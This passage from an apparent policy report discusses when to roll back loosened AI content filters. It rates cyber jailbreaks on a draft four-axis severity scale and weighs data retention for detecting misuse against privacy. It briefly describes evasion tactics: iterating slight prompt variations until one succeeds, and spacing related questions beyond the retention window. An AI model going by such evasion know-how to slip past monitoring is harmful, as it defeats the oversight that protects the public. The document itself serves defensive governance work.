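The safety staff on duty should have the authority to restore the old filter without asking anyone responsible for sales. A mistaken rollback would unnecessarily block some honest users' requests for some hours, whereas waiting for a meeting could let an attacker finish. Returning to the looser filter is less urgent, so it should require a written review and the agreement of someone who did not design the update.

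### Rating a reported jailbreak

A rule about "severe" jailbreaks requires a way to measure severity. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, described in the previous section, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up the scores on four axes, and each axis has a weakness.

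| Axis | What it measures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | The score can fall when a rival releases a better tool |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A narrow jailbreak can still do great damage |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to produce a working attack | Automation can make a difficult technique easy |
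| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | The score can jump as soon as someone publishes it |

Because the scale adds the scores, a jailbreak that gives experts a large advantage can get a modest total if it is narrow, hard to use and secret. Anthropic lets assessors raise the level in such cases, for example if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. They can also raise it if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the final level depend partly on the assessor.

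The scale covers only cybersecurity, and it rates jailbreaks one at a time. If a company loosens its rule and attackers benefit from answers that the new rule allows, there is no jailbreak to score. Rollback conditions therefore also need to cover harm from permitted uses.

Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A company should restore a loosened filter well before that point, perhaps for any confirmed jailbreak rated CJS-3 or higher.

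*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks. The system resembles the standard severity scores for software flaws and covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. If several companies used the same scale, outsiders could compare the jailbreaks that followed each loosening of a filter.

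### Privacy and data retention

A company can detect misuse spread over many sessions only if it keeps some record of them, which is one reason Anthropic retains data for 30 days. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, one attack Anthropic hopes to find is sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

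Thirty days of retention is short for the comparisons described above. If a company announces a loosening four weeks after releasing it, it will already have deleted most conversations from before the release. It can run both filters while it still has the text and keep only the scores and counts, which reveal much less about users, but it can't later apply a better reviewer to the deleted conversations. If someone spaces related questions more than a month apart, the company will never have two of them in storage together unless the system flagged one.

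Many banks, hospitals and law firms object to even this much storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets them keep the data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software analyses it for patterns of misuse. Alerts go to the customer's security staff. Pogorelec reports that the system entered public beta in November 2026 and that its alerts contain no prompts or responses. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

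This protects confidential material but makes it harder to learn from loosening the filter. Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations to check whether an alert was right, and the company does not train its filters on them, even if they contain misuse the filter missed. Alerts to the customer work well when an outsider has stolen the customer's access key. They would not help if the customer were taking part in the misuse, although Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations.

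A company could instead keep a narrower set of conversations for longer. For 90 days after a loosening, for example, it could keep those that the old filter would have blocked. In the first section's example, that would be about 200,000 of every million biology requests, only 99 of them harmful. The company would be storing many people's medical questions to find a few attackers. That might be justified for a filter against biological weapons, but it would be much harder to justify for one against cheating in games.
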